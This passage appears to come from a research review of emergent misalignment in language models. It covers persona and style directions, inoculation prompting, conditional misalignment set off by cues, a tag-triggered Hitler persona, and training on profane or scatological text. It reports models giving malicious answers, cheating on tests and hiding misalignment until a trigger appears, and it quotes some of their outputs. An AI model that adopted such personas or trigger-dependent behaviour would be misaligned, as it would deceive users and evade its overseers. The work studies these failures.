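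A comically evil character has a distinctive style as well as bad morals, so this steering changes both. Most of the other nine features seem to represent kinds of writing, including sarcastic advice, satire, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. But the features affect conduct in different ways. The toxic feature makes the model recommend more crimes without making factual errors more frequent, while the satire feature can cause factual errors.

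Text statistics can explain nearly all of this. Satire and villains' dialogue are full of terrible advice, so training on terrible advice should strengthen the features for those genres. Wang and colleagues explain it in much the same way, except that they take the feature to represent a simulated character.

They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. After they rewarded a version without safety training for writing insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". This training supplied only a score for each answer, so the model had no examples of such talk to copy. It must have drawn on something it already had, but that could equally be a character or a cluster of associated text.

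### Traits in a base model

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looked for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous traits in intermediate versions of OLMo-3-7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a man called Alex, who either intended harm or was harmless, and had the model continue a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's wallet. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or failed to show the intended trait. The researchers then subtracted the model's average activity on the harmless continuations from its average on the evil ones to get a direction for evil.

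The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method works only on a model that can already write coherent text. The evil direction reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour direction barely worked by the end of pretraining. The researchers attribute these differences to how common and how simple each trait is in web text. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could steer the finished assistant.

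During post-training, supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate example replies) reduced only the effect of the impoliteness direction. The effects of the evil and sycophancy directions fell only at the next stage, DPO. Impoliteness is largely a matter of tone, so this is some evidence that training can change tone and conduct separately. But the directions for evil and impoliteness developed in parallel during pretraining, and the researchers suspect that the two are intertwined.

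The evil direction also carried over between forms of writing. A direction taken from stories about Alex raised the evil score of dialogues by 25.5 points out of 100, compared with 18.8 for one taken from dialogues. The direction therefore can't depend entirely on the layout of one kind of document. It may still depend on words and events that evil stories and evil dialogues share, in which case text statistics could explain the result. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, although most of its early evil directions had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

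### The Assistant among other roles

*The Assistant Axis* started from characters instead of single traits. The researchers had three chat models answer 240 questions as themselves and as each of 275 characters, including a reviewer, a bard and a ghost. They averaged each model's activity over its answers in each role. The axis is the average for the model's normal answers minus the average for all the roles it fully adopted.

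It nearly matches the direction along which the roles differ most. In all three models, evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie towards the Assistant's end, while bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lie towards the other.

To test whether this arrangement came from pretraining, the researchers ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the chat version's answers. The main directions of difference were nearly identical in the two versions. They then used the axis from two chat models to steer the corresponding base models. When the text began "My job is to", steering towards the Assistant made the speaker more often a therapist or consultant and less often someone with a religious purpose. So the base models seem to contain the helpful human types from which post-training built the Assistant. But a bard's answers look very different from a consultant's, so a base model could separate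 them by style alone.

Other results also suggest that the axis mixes style with character. Steering a model far from the Assistant end often produces mystical, theatrical prose. In simulated conversations, requests for a particular authorial voice, such as "rougher, more ironic", tended to move models away from that end. So did emotional confessions and questions about the model's own nature.

The axis affects the model's behavior. Keeping the model's activity on the axis from falling below its usual level cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. But position on the axis doesn't measure how good a character is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model that had just played the demon was more likely to answer a harmful request.

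### The same words from a different writer

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to remove this confusion by keeping the text fixed. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first answered a question under a neutral prompt that named no speaker. It then read that answer twice, once after a prompt describing a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing a cautious and helpful writer. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in the model's activity on those words had to come from the prompt's description of the writer.

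Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions and 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code). The four strongest directions of difference in each field formed a subspace, and the eight strongest across all the fields formed a shared "persona core". The same procedure with 12 pairs of styles per field, such as formal versus casual and terse versus florid, produced a "style core". Twelve contrasts of subject produced a "topic core".

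The persona subspaces were similar across fields, with an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give 0.0008. The style subspaces overlapped even more, at 0.801, perhaps because formal writing looks much the same in medicine and in code. To see whether persona was just a kind of style, Nadaf compared the two cores using

$$X = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\cos^2\theta_i$$

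where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets of eight directions when they are lined up as closely as possible. If the cores coincided, $X$ would be 1. It was 0.182 for persona and style, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. For persona and topic it was 0.097. Both figures are far above the chance level of 0.0016, which means that the model's idea of a reckless writer includes some style.

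The 82% depends on what the style core covers. Twelve contrasts like formal against casual leave out most of what makes a forum recognisable, such as its jokes, layout and usual complaints. Nadaf acknowledges that other prompts could have put the boundary between style and character elsewhere. The persona prompts also stated that the writer was harmful, so the core may partly represent harm as an idea. Because the prompt told the model who was writing, the model didn't have to infer anything from the writer's voice.

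Nadaf then tested whether this subspace affects behaviour, using a version of it from three of the model's 48 layers. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the subspace from the model's activity throughout the same training reduced this to 0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the misalignment rate from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as the strength increased, with at least 98% of answers still coherent. A random vector had no such effect.

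These effects are large, and the subspace existed before the bad training began. But removing it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. Nadaf can't tell whether the removal blocked misalignment in particular or the ability to represent any character. The random subspace was also an imperfect control, since it probably carried less of the model's normal activity. When Nadaf removed the real subspace only after training, misalignment fell by about a third.

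The subspace also overlapped considerably with the Assistant direction. Removing that overlap did not change the removal result, but the version Nadaf used still contained whatever it shared with style. A more direct test of character would also remove the style core and repeat both experiments.

Another result bears on whether the model infers a writer's intentions. Nadaf calculated the first training step on insecure code, with and without a request that presented the code as teaching material. The step pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers when the user hadn't asked for insecure code. That fits an inference about intent, but a first step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed the model even further towards misalignment. After 375 steps, models trained with the teaching request gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained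 without it. The request therefore didn't protect this model against misalignment in the way it had protected GPT-4o.

All of these results come from one moderately sized model that had already gone through assistant training, so they can't show whether pretraining created the subspace.

### Moving a direction into another model

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give better evidence about where such directions come from. They fine-tuned base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and compared each model's activity on misaligned and aligned answers. They then added the resulting direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source, such as the original base model. Across three training runs, this made an average of 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same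 size.

The effect is small, but it also appeared on twenty new questions that were not used to find the direction. On these, the rate in the base model was 6.3% with the direction, compared with 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with none. The base model had not been trained on the insecure code or as an assistant, so it must already have been able to respond to the direction.

A direction that produces misaligned answers in one model can fail to do so in another. The same kind of direction produced none in 800 attempts with the original chat model. A second direction, built without any misaligned models, raised that model's rate of misaligned answers to 11.5%. The two directions overlapped only modestly, so it would be misleading to speak of a single evil direction.

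Drake and Eberstadt also compared directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice, correcting for the fact that a model's activity varies much more in some directions than in others. This correction alone reduced the similarity between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. After it, insecure code and medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and every other pair was at 0.12 or below. Repeated training runs on the same code gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Li and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in Olmo, with medical and financial advice close together and code unrelated to medicine. Nadaf found that three models trained on different bad advice had changed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. How much these supposed characters have in common evidently depends on the model and the method of comparison.

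The fine-tuning method also mattered. Training on insecure code with LoRA made 3.4% of the chat model's answers misaligned, while training all of the model's weights on the same code made 0.3% misaligned. This difference is hard to explain with a simple version of the speaker view, because the 6,000 programs give the same evidence about their author either way. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation, which is similar to Cundy's for his LoRA results, is that a small add-on tends to use a persona the model already has, while full training can learn the narrow skill. In terms of the mixture formula, LoRA mostly changes the speakers' shares, and full training changes what a speaker writes.

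Bad medical advice caused misalignment rates of 25% with LoRA and 22% with full training. Removing the medically trained model's own direction as it answered cut its rate from about 21% to 10%, but removing the direction derived from insecure code didn't help. Pushing the model away from the direction during full training on medical advice instead raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%. The optimiser may have compensated for the push, which would explain why Nadaf got such a different result by removing a subspace altogether.

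### What a model can tell but doesn't report

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether models use what a classifier can read from their internal activity. Six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a person or an AI wrote each of a set of German texts, which included short chat messages, segments of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock compared these judgements with probes of the models' internal activity and with classifiers that only counted words or short strings of characters.

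The table shows the chance of ranking a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' scores come from the relative probabilities they gave to the two possible answers.

| Judge | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 89% | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Probes of the models' activity (median) | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
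| Qwen3 8B, base | 32% | 40% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 29% | 24% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 48% | 46% | 47% |
| OLMo 2 7B, post-trained | 58% | 38% | 38% |

The probes did well, but no better than word counts. On the chat messages, a probe that used only the average of the words' input embeddings, before the network had processed them, reached 85%. The probes' success is therefore not evidence that the models have a developed idea of the author. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on newspaper text reversed the human and AI labels on the chat messages. Features that mark AI writing in newspaper text can mark human writing in chat, so these models don't seem to have a single direction for "an AI wrote this" that works everywhere. This is what we would expect if text statistics explained the results.

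The models used the information poorly in their answers, and post-training made the answers worse on average in all six model families. Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. Its score rose to 94% on the newspaper segments and 84% on the textbook summaries but was only 34% on the chats. The model had learned to report a difference that holds for news, and it applied the same rule to the chats, where the difference is reversed.

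Post-training can also improve how a model uses what it represents. Probes classified statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as true or false almost perfectly, but the base version of Apertus ranked the false ones as more likely to be true. Supervised fine-tuning corrected this almost completely. So a model that gives a wrong answer about who wrote a text may still represent the difference between the possible writers.

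### From a trait to a community

A direction for "evil" does not by itself represent a community. A poisoner in a novel, a 4chan poster and a fraudster might all score high on it, though they differ in skill, humour, spelling and knowledge of medicine. To represent any of these speakers, a model would have to link such traits to each other.

*The Assistant Axis* hints that models group kinds of people. In Qwen and Llama, the teenager, the amateur and the procrastinator fall near one end of the second-largest dimension of difference between roles, far from collective beings such as a hive or a swarm. But the models were given these roles by name, so they didn't have to recognise an amateur from the way one writes, and the grouping may reflect stereotypes about the words "teenager" and "amateur".

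A closer test would compare two communities that discuss the same subjects in the same register, such as two programming forums with different attitudes to security. Researchers could take the difference between a model's average activations on posts from the two forums, remove the components along known style and topic directions, and steer the model with the rest. If its answers then showed traits of one forum's members that did not appear in the sampled posts, such as their attitude to medical risk, the model would have linked those traits to the ones in the posts. If only its security advice changed, the direction would represent something much narrower.

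## Fine-tuning on the same content in a different voice or frame

Researchers have fine-tuned one model on flawed programs written when users had not asked for flaws, and another on the same programs written when users had. Both models learn to write the same answers, so if they later behave differently on unrelated questions, the difference must come from the request. Other experiments keep an answer's facts or subject and change its voice. These controls make it easier to tell whether a model has learned about the writer or only about the text, although changing the voice usually changes some of the content too.

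### Who asked for the code

Betley and colleagues used the same 6,000 flawed answers in their insecure and educational datasets, but in the educational set the user requests the flaws for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Their secure dataset pairs the insecure set's requests with sound code.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational and secure sets, with seven runs of each. Both sets of models gave almost no misaligned answers on the usual eight questions. For comparison, the *Peer Review File* cites a misalignment rate of 48% for GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code.

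On the speaker view, the request changes how much an answer reveals about its writer. Suppose that, given an ordinary request, a helpful programmer hands over flawed code without comment 1% of the time and a saboteur does so 90% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 90. If the saboteur's probability starts at 0.1%, two examples raise it to about 89%. But if a teacher asks for flawed code, both supply it 90% of the time. Each example then leaves the odds unchanged, and after 6,000 of them the saboteur's probability is still 0.1%.

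This calculation is sensitive to how often the saboteur obliges the teacher. If he did so 95% of the time instead of 90%, he would become the likelier writer after about 130 examples. So either fine-tuning doesn't add up evidence this strictly, or the saboteur is no more willing than anyone else to help a teacher. The teaching request also doesn't always protect a model. Nadaf's Qwen model became at least as misaligned when the request was included as when it was left out.

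Changing the speaker labels can matter as much as changing the request. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on conversations labeled either "User" and "Assistant" or "User_1" and "User_2". After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time with the first pair of labels and 5.6% with the second. After training on secure code, the rates were 2.6% and 1.6%.

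Weakened assistant training can't explain this difference, because a base model has had no assistant training to lose. The speaker view can explain it. Many people on the web write insecure code out of carelessness or haste, so such code from "User_2" is weak evidence about that user's morals, while an AI assistant that plants security flaws is more sinister. But the web also contains many stories in which an AI turns on people, and a model could have learned from those pages to associate the word "Assistant" with bad behaviour. The result shows that the label changes what a model learns from the code, but not whether the label stands for a person or a body of text.

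### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The educational dataset suggested inoculation prompting, a way to train a model on flawed data without spoiling its character. A developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, keeps the training answers the same, and leaves the request out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this with harmless habits. They trained models on solutions to school maths problems, all written in capitalised Spanish. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish". When they later asked it only to be concise, it answered in capitalised English 75% of the time. Another version, trained with an instruction to use capitals, answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. Each model had mostly learned the habit that was not in its training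 instruction.

They then trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art. Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases. When the instruction was removed after training, the models still wrote insecure code, cheated or expressed odd tastes, but they rarely turned malicious in other contexts.

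Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors worked well, while a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention errors had no effect. Both models had trained on the same unusual answers, so the difference is good evidence against the idea that any unusual training damages the Assistant.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen that a made-up assistant called Alice speaks German and another called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers. If the instruction during this training was "You are a helpful assistant", the model later spoke German even as Bob, but if it was "You are Alice", the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. Naming Alice did not prevent the spread of German in a model that hadn't first been taught about her. Training on German answers from someone already known to speak German evidently did little to change how the model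 spoke as anyone else, as the speaker view predicts. In a similar test where Alice wrote in capitals, naming her only partly stopped the capitals from spreading.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had the same idea independently, and the two papers share a title. They measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and how well it prevented the model from learning that behaviour. The correlations in four tests ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. A simple calculation shows why we might expect this. If $p$ is the probability of the behaviour under the training prompt and $a$ is its log-odds, then

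$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial a} = 1 - p$$

so an example pushes hard on the model when the behaviour is unlikely and gently when it is already likely. An instruction that raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9 cuts the push from 0.99 to 0.10. The formula doesn't mention a speaker, and a model that had learned only which texts follow which instructions would obey it too.

The calculation fails in one case. Wichers and colleagues trained a Qwen base model on programs that pass a visible test but don't solve the problem. None of their instructions made the untrained model cheat, so training should have pushed it toward cheating almost as strongly with the instructions as without. The instructions reduced cheating anyway. The model may have learned to cheat only when it saw the instruction.

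The experiment closest to training on one community's text used 24,000 posts and replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue with them. Wichers and colleagues kept only replies that were both persuasive and toxic, and trained a Qwen base model to write them. When the training prompt asked for a mean and disrespectful reply, the model was less abusive under an ordinary prompt and slightly more persuasive. So a model can learn how a forum argues without learning all of its rudeness, if the training prompt asks for that rudeness. Persuasiveness and abuse are both qualities of the reply itself, though. When Wichers and colleagues tested how readily the models complied with harmful requests outside the forum, the training instruction made no significant difference.

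### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that the educational models could still give misaligned answers when a request resembled their training data. They put the usual questions inside a request that mentioned preparing materials for a class, said the purpose was legitimate, and said the answer should not contain deliberate errors. GPT-4.1's misalignment rate rose from almost zero to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. One educational model, asked about gender roles in this way, replied that women belong in the kitchen. The effect depends on the model, since GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%.

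This fits poorly with two explanations of the original result. If benign cues in the teaching requests had prevented the misalignment, as the *Nature* referee suggested, the same cues should have kept the models well behaved in the new test, but they set off the misalignment instead. And if training had selected a teacher's helper, mentioning a class should have brought out that helper's good behaviour.

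Inoculated models can still give misaligned answers when the system message differs from the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with other system messages. It gave misaligned answers even with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not produce them in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

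Diluting the bad data can also hide the misalignment. When the training data was 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time. The rate rose to 43.3% when a system message told it to put its answer into a Python template. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

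Li and colleagues' distance account predicts much of this, since under it harm should be greatest on prompts that resemble the training prompts. But within the right frame, the harm still spreads to subjects that the training never covered. Poisoned recipes have nothing to do with making money, yet the fish model gave misaligned advice 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The model must already connect different kinds of bad behaviour, and the frame seems to determine when that connection takes effect. Dubiński and colleagues describe this pattern using the term "conditional personas".

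These results also complicate a popular explanation for why misalignment spreads. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans argues that an assistant who is ethical about everything except Python code would be a very strange character that hardly appears in pretraining data. On his account, training favours a generally bad assistant because it is more probable from the start. But GPT-4.1 can become an assistant that writes insecure code and is otherwise decent, if the training prompts explain why the code is insecure. It can also become one that is dangerous mainly in contexts involving the sea. Perhaps fine-tuning can produce such characters even though they are improbable. However, the concept of a persona explains less if a persona can have many such conditions.

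The apparent success of inoculation may have the same cause. The LessWrong post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examined seven setups and found that models often learn to show a trait only in the context where they learned it. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next weakened this effect, and some of the unwanted behaviour came back. So part of what looks like a change in the inferred speaker may be the model tying the trait to one fixed instruction.

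### Old bird names and a dictator's favourite composer

Fine-tuning on a period's vocabulary alone can lead a model to adopt that period's facts and views. In the bird-name experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to answer other questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The old names refer to the same birds, so the training directly taught the model a different voice much more than different facts.

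Text statistics can easily explain this result. Old bird names appear mostly in old books, and the same books contain old science and old opinions, so a model doesn't need to represent a Victorian naturalist to connect them. The speaker view explains the result equally well. The experiment shows that fine-tuning a model on a voice can change the beliefs it expresses, but it can't distinguish between these explanations, because voice and beliefs occur together on real pages.

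The same group also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers about personal matters, such as a favourite composer. Every answer matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and none mentioned him or politics. Each question told the model to put its answer between special tags, and the training data included 3,000 ordinary examples without the tags. Dubiński and colleagues report that the resulting models, when asked their name with the tags present, answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. About 11% of their answers to the usual questions were misaligned. Without the tags, they behaved normally.

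This is a better test of inference about a speaker, because many people like Wagner and only the combination of answers identifies one man. Evans told Qureshi that the model also expressed Hitler's political attitudes, which the researchers had carefully kept out of the training data, and that similar training worked with American presidents, including the earliest ones. A biography might list many of the 90 facts on one page in the third person, but the model had to connect them with the "I" of its own answers and then speak as that person about other topics. A chain of associations through the name could still produce this behavior, but the name would then function largely as a speaker variable.

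Famous people are a favourable case, however, because thousands of pages gather their traits under one name. No such pages exist for the typical curtain seller with a broken login form, so a model that can piece together Hitler's persona from his tastes may be much worse at piecing together hers.

### The same facts with swearing

The LessWrong post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a more direct attempt to change only the voice. Its author asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to talk about topics taken from Wikipedia article titles. Another model then rewrote the answers with frequent swearing, under instructions to keep them factual and helpful. Two models checked each rewrite and rejected any that insulted the reader or added speculation, which left about 2,000. The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama on these and another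 on the original polite answers.

The usual judge gave low scores to harmless answers that contained a lot of swearing, including 10 out of 100 for a crude but friendly account of a seed vault. A replacement judge, told to ignore tone, was less biased but still gave 0 to an answer in which the model's one wish was for the FBI's complete files on the rock band The Doors. Automatic scoring can therefore greatly overstate the misalignment rate of a model with a rough voice.

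The author read the 75 answers with the worst scores and marked about 10 as clearly malicious and two more as merely selfish. (One copy of the post gives the malicious count as "1075", which is almost certainly "10/75" with the slash missing.) The model trained on polite answers gave no malicious ones.

The swearing model's behavior changed, but it seldom sounded like a villain. It insulted a bored user and then offered to help. In answers about ruling the world, it often proposed far-left policies, such as a global minimum wage, and justified them by their benefits. In one of its worst answers, it asked for help finding a woman who had left the speaker. The author concluded that everything the model wrote was consistent with "the type of person who swears a lot", and that even the harmful answers resembled ordinary human nastiness more than cartoonish evil.

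These answers fit the speaker view well, since the encyclopedia-style explanations of seed vaults contain no recommendations for a minimum wage or instructions to be rude to bored people. They also fit text statistics, because comment sections where people swear contain plenty of insults and political opinions. They fit general damage to the Assistant less well, because that wouldn't explain why the insecure-code models and the swearing models went wrong in such different ways. However, the person who sorted the answers knew the hypothesis, relatives checked only ten of them, and the model was small.

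### Strange tastes, excrement and enlightenment

Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, began by asking misaligned models about art. Models trained on medical disinformation, lies or cheating tended to like things that most people dislike. Woodruff then trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time, a higher rate than Gupta and colleagues later got from similar training on a small Llama model. Training GPT-4.1 on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had a much smaller effect.

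We should expect the link to work in both directions. If villainy $v$ makes odd taste $o$ more probable, then odd taste makes villainy more probable by the same factor:

$$\frac{p(o \mid v)}{p(o)} = \frac{p(v \mid o)}{p(v)}$$

This holds for a speaker's traits as well as for the words in a text. It may also explain why an instruction to be malicious inoculated a model against strange taste in music. If the model already expects villains to have odd tastes, it learns nothing new about a villain from a fondness for recorder solos.

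Readers of Woodruff's post suggested ways to test what the model was picking up. One proposed having it recommend doom metal in a forum for doom metal fans, where that unpopular taste is normal. If misalignment comes from a persona that enjoys flouting the people around it, it should disappear there. Another wanted to separate evil opinions from unpopular ones by testing the model on unpopular but decent views, such as doubts about the advice to follow your passion. Under both proposals, a statement is evidence about the speaker's character only in relation to its audience, which a count of odd words can't capture.

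In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) trained a GPT model on harmless answers about excrement, written by Claude. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that it wanted to hack things. Training on Claude's normal answers to the same questions, as a control, produced less harm. But the model initially assigned much lower probability to the scatological answers. Its average loss on them at the start of training was about 6 nats per token (a typical token probability of about 0.25%), compared with about 3 nats (about 5%) for the normal answers, so the scatological training had to change the model more.

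A follow-up post, *will non dual crap cause emergent misalignment*, kept the answers about excrement but rewrote them in the voice of non-dual spirituality, which holds that the self and the world are one. An answer might describe a litter box and its owner as undivided awareness. These answers were even more surprising, at about 7 nats, yet the post reports that they did not cause emergent misalignment. If the result holds up, neither surprise nor subject matter alone can explain the earlier misalignment, and the change of voice made the difference.

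Someone who answers every question with dog dirt is probably trying to annoy people, while someone who finds awareness in it is probably trying to be wise. The places where people write each kind of thing differ in the same way. Both posts are informal work by individuals, with little repetition, so they provide better grounds for ruling out simple explanations than for establishing a new one.

### A broken chatbot, or just likelier words

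The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed that these odd cases arise because recent base models have already learned how chatbots normally behave. Their pretraining data now includes a great deal of text by and about AI assistants. When nostalgebraist gave DeepSeek-V3.1-Base some of the usual test questions in a chat layout, it mostly answered like a polished assistant, although it had never had assistant training. On this account, such a model has learned that a normal assistant doesn't give scatological answers or plant security flaws, so training on these replies teaches it that the assistant is not working normally.

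The model has had so much assistant training that it would take a large change for it to stop writing as an assistant. Writing as the "evil version of ChatGPT" that people coax out of chatbots and post online would be a smaller change. In one of about 30 samples, the untrained DeepSeek model wrote in the assistant's place that it would like to kill the president, so some such character was already available to it.

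This explanation fits the experiment with labels very well. Insecure code from "User_2" breaks no expectation about assistants, and it caused a tenth as much misalignment. The explanation also accounts for why training on popular tastes is safer than training on unpopular ones, since an assistant might well praise *The Godfather*. It has trouble with the swearing model and the spiritual one. An ordinary assistant wouldn't swear throughout an encyclopedia article or describe a stool sample in spiritual terms, yet neither model turned evil. So the particular way the training text departs from normal assistant behavior must determine what kind of speaker the model learns to imitate. Researchers could test the explanation further by repeating the training on a base model whose pretraining text predates popular chatbots, which should be less likely to turn evil.

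A plainer account is that fine-tuning makes certain words more likely and everything else follows from them. Let $w$ be the event that an answer begins with swearing and $h$ the event that it is harmful. Then

$$p(h) = p(w)\,p(h \mid w) + \left(1 - p(w)\right)p(h \mid \text{not } w)$$

If the original model almost never swears but is often harmful once it does, training could raise $p(h)$ just by raising $p(w)$, with no change in what follows a swear word. The profanity post proposes checking this by cutting off the swearing model's answers at the first swear word and letting the original model continue. If its continuations are just as harmful as the swearing model's, a change in the opening words is enough to explain the harm.

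That wouldn't refute the speaker view, since the original model could itself be inferring a foul-mouthed person from the first swear word. It would show only that fine-tuning didn't need to change the character behind the swearing. The swearing model's clean answers would be more informative, because if they are also ruder or more selfish than the original model's, the training has changed more than its vocabulary. The simplest form of the plain account has already failed this test with insecure code, because the answers about ruling the world usually contain no code.

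### Contest write-ups as a test case

A CTF write-up contains a working attack that the target's owner invited. The same code could appear in a forum where people boast about real victims, or an assistant could slip it into a program for a user who doesn't know it is there. The table shows what each view predicts for a model trained on the code in each setting.

| Setting of the code | The model infers an author | The model tracks what occurs together | Fine-tuning weakens the Assistant |
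|---|---|---|---|
| Contest write-up | Bolder and fond of puzzles, perhaps with fewer caveats, but not malicious | Contest slang and talk of hacking, mostly on technical prompts | Some harm, as from any unfamiliar voice |
| Hostile forum | Malice on many subjects, even in polite prose | Abuse and boasting, mostly on prompts that resemble the forum | About as much harm as the write-up |
| Slipped to an unwitting user in a polite voice | Deceit and malice on many subjects, with no change in manners | Harm mostly on requests for code | Least harm, because the voice is still the Assistant's |

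The insecure-code experiments resemble the last row, and they favour the speaker view over a view based on voice alone, because GPT-4.1 became broadly malicious even though the assistant's manner in the training examples was normal. The educational dataset includes permission, like the first row, but lacks a contest player's voice. None of the experiments described here trained a model on contest write-ups, so they don't show whether a model would connect that voice with permission or with attack.

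Comparing real write-ups with real forum posts wouldn't settle the matter, because the two differ in voice, permission and much else. A better design would separate them:

1. Take code from old contest challenges and keep it identical in every dataset.
2. Write the surrounding prose in a contest player's voice, a hostile forum's voice and a textbook's voice.
3. For each voice, make one version in which the target's owner has invited the attack and one in which the owner knows nothing about it. This gives six datasets, all presented as the assistant's replies.
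4. Add a dataset of harmless logic puzzles in the contest player's voice, to measure what the voice does without an attack.
5. After training, ask about money, medicine and other subjects far from security. Ask each question both plainly and in a frame that mentions contests, since Dubiński and colleagues' models often looked safe until the right cue appeared.
6. Have another model rewrite every answer in neutral prose before the judge sees it, so that a rough voice doesn't count as bad conduct.

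If misalignment depends on permission regardless of voice, the model has probably learned something about the writer's intentions. The most informative datasets combine voice and permission in ways that are rare on the web, such as a cheerful contest-style account of robbing a stranger or a foul-mouthed post about an authorised test. For these datasets, simple co-occurrence can base its prediction on little except the voice, so it predicts that the cheerful robbery account will do less damage than the foul-mouthed post. The speaker view predicts the reverse. If all six datasets do similar damage and the puzzles do almost as much, the training has probably just weakened the Assistant.

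A design like this would need many training runs. Eight questions with 100 answers each can distinguish a misalignment rate of 3% from one of 1% in a single pair of models, but models trained on the same data can differ by far more than that. Dubiński and colleagues tried to inoculate GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When they later tested the models with the message "When roleplaying, be funny!", models from some runs never gave Hitler's name, while others gave it 90% of the time.

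## Whether human-written web pages can give an assistant a new character

Language models wrote most of the bad training data in experiments on emergent misalignment. For example, Claude wrote the answers in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, and another model added the swearing in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. But if a model first learned about villains from the web, training it on pages about villains ought to make it act like one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the pages that most strongly activate misalignment features and fine-tuned models on them. The models mostly became incoherent, but training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages did make them somewhat malicious.

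### Which pages activate the features

Vetter and colleagues used four open-weight chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They found candidate features much as Wang and colleagues had in GPT-4o, then steered with each one. About a fifth of the 126 candidates made a model misaligned while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent. The strongest, in Gemma 3, responds to requests that the assistant play an uncensored or evil character. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning Gemma 3 on bad advice had made at most 35% misaligned.

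They then sampled a million web pages from Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, with equal numbers from 24 topics. They scored each page $y$ for each feature $i$ by the feature's average activity over the page's tokens,

$$Z_i(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t a_i(y_t)$$

which favours pages that keep the feature active throughout over pages with one striking word. They did this for 23 features and examined the thousand highest-scoring pages for each.

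Many of these pages describe fictional villains, often in encyclopedia-style entries written by fans on fandom sites. Others are about domination, including coercive relationships and vigilantes who present their violence as self-defence. The sarcasm features responded to mockery on many subjects, and for some of these features no topic supplied more than 10% of the top pages. Most of the top pages were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, or fandom descriptions. Few adult pages activated any given feature, but those that did activated it strongly, sometimes only because their advertising sounded urgent.

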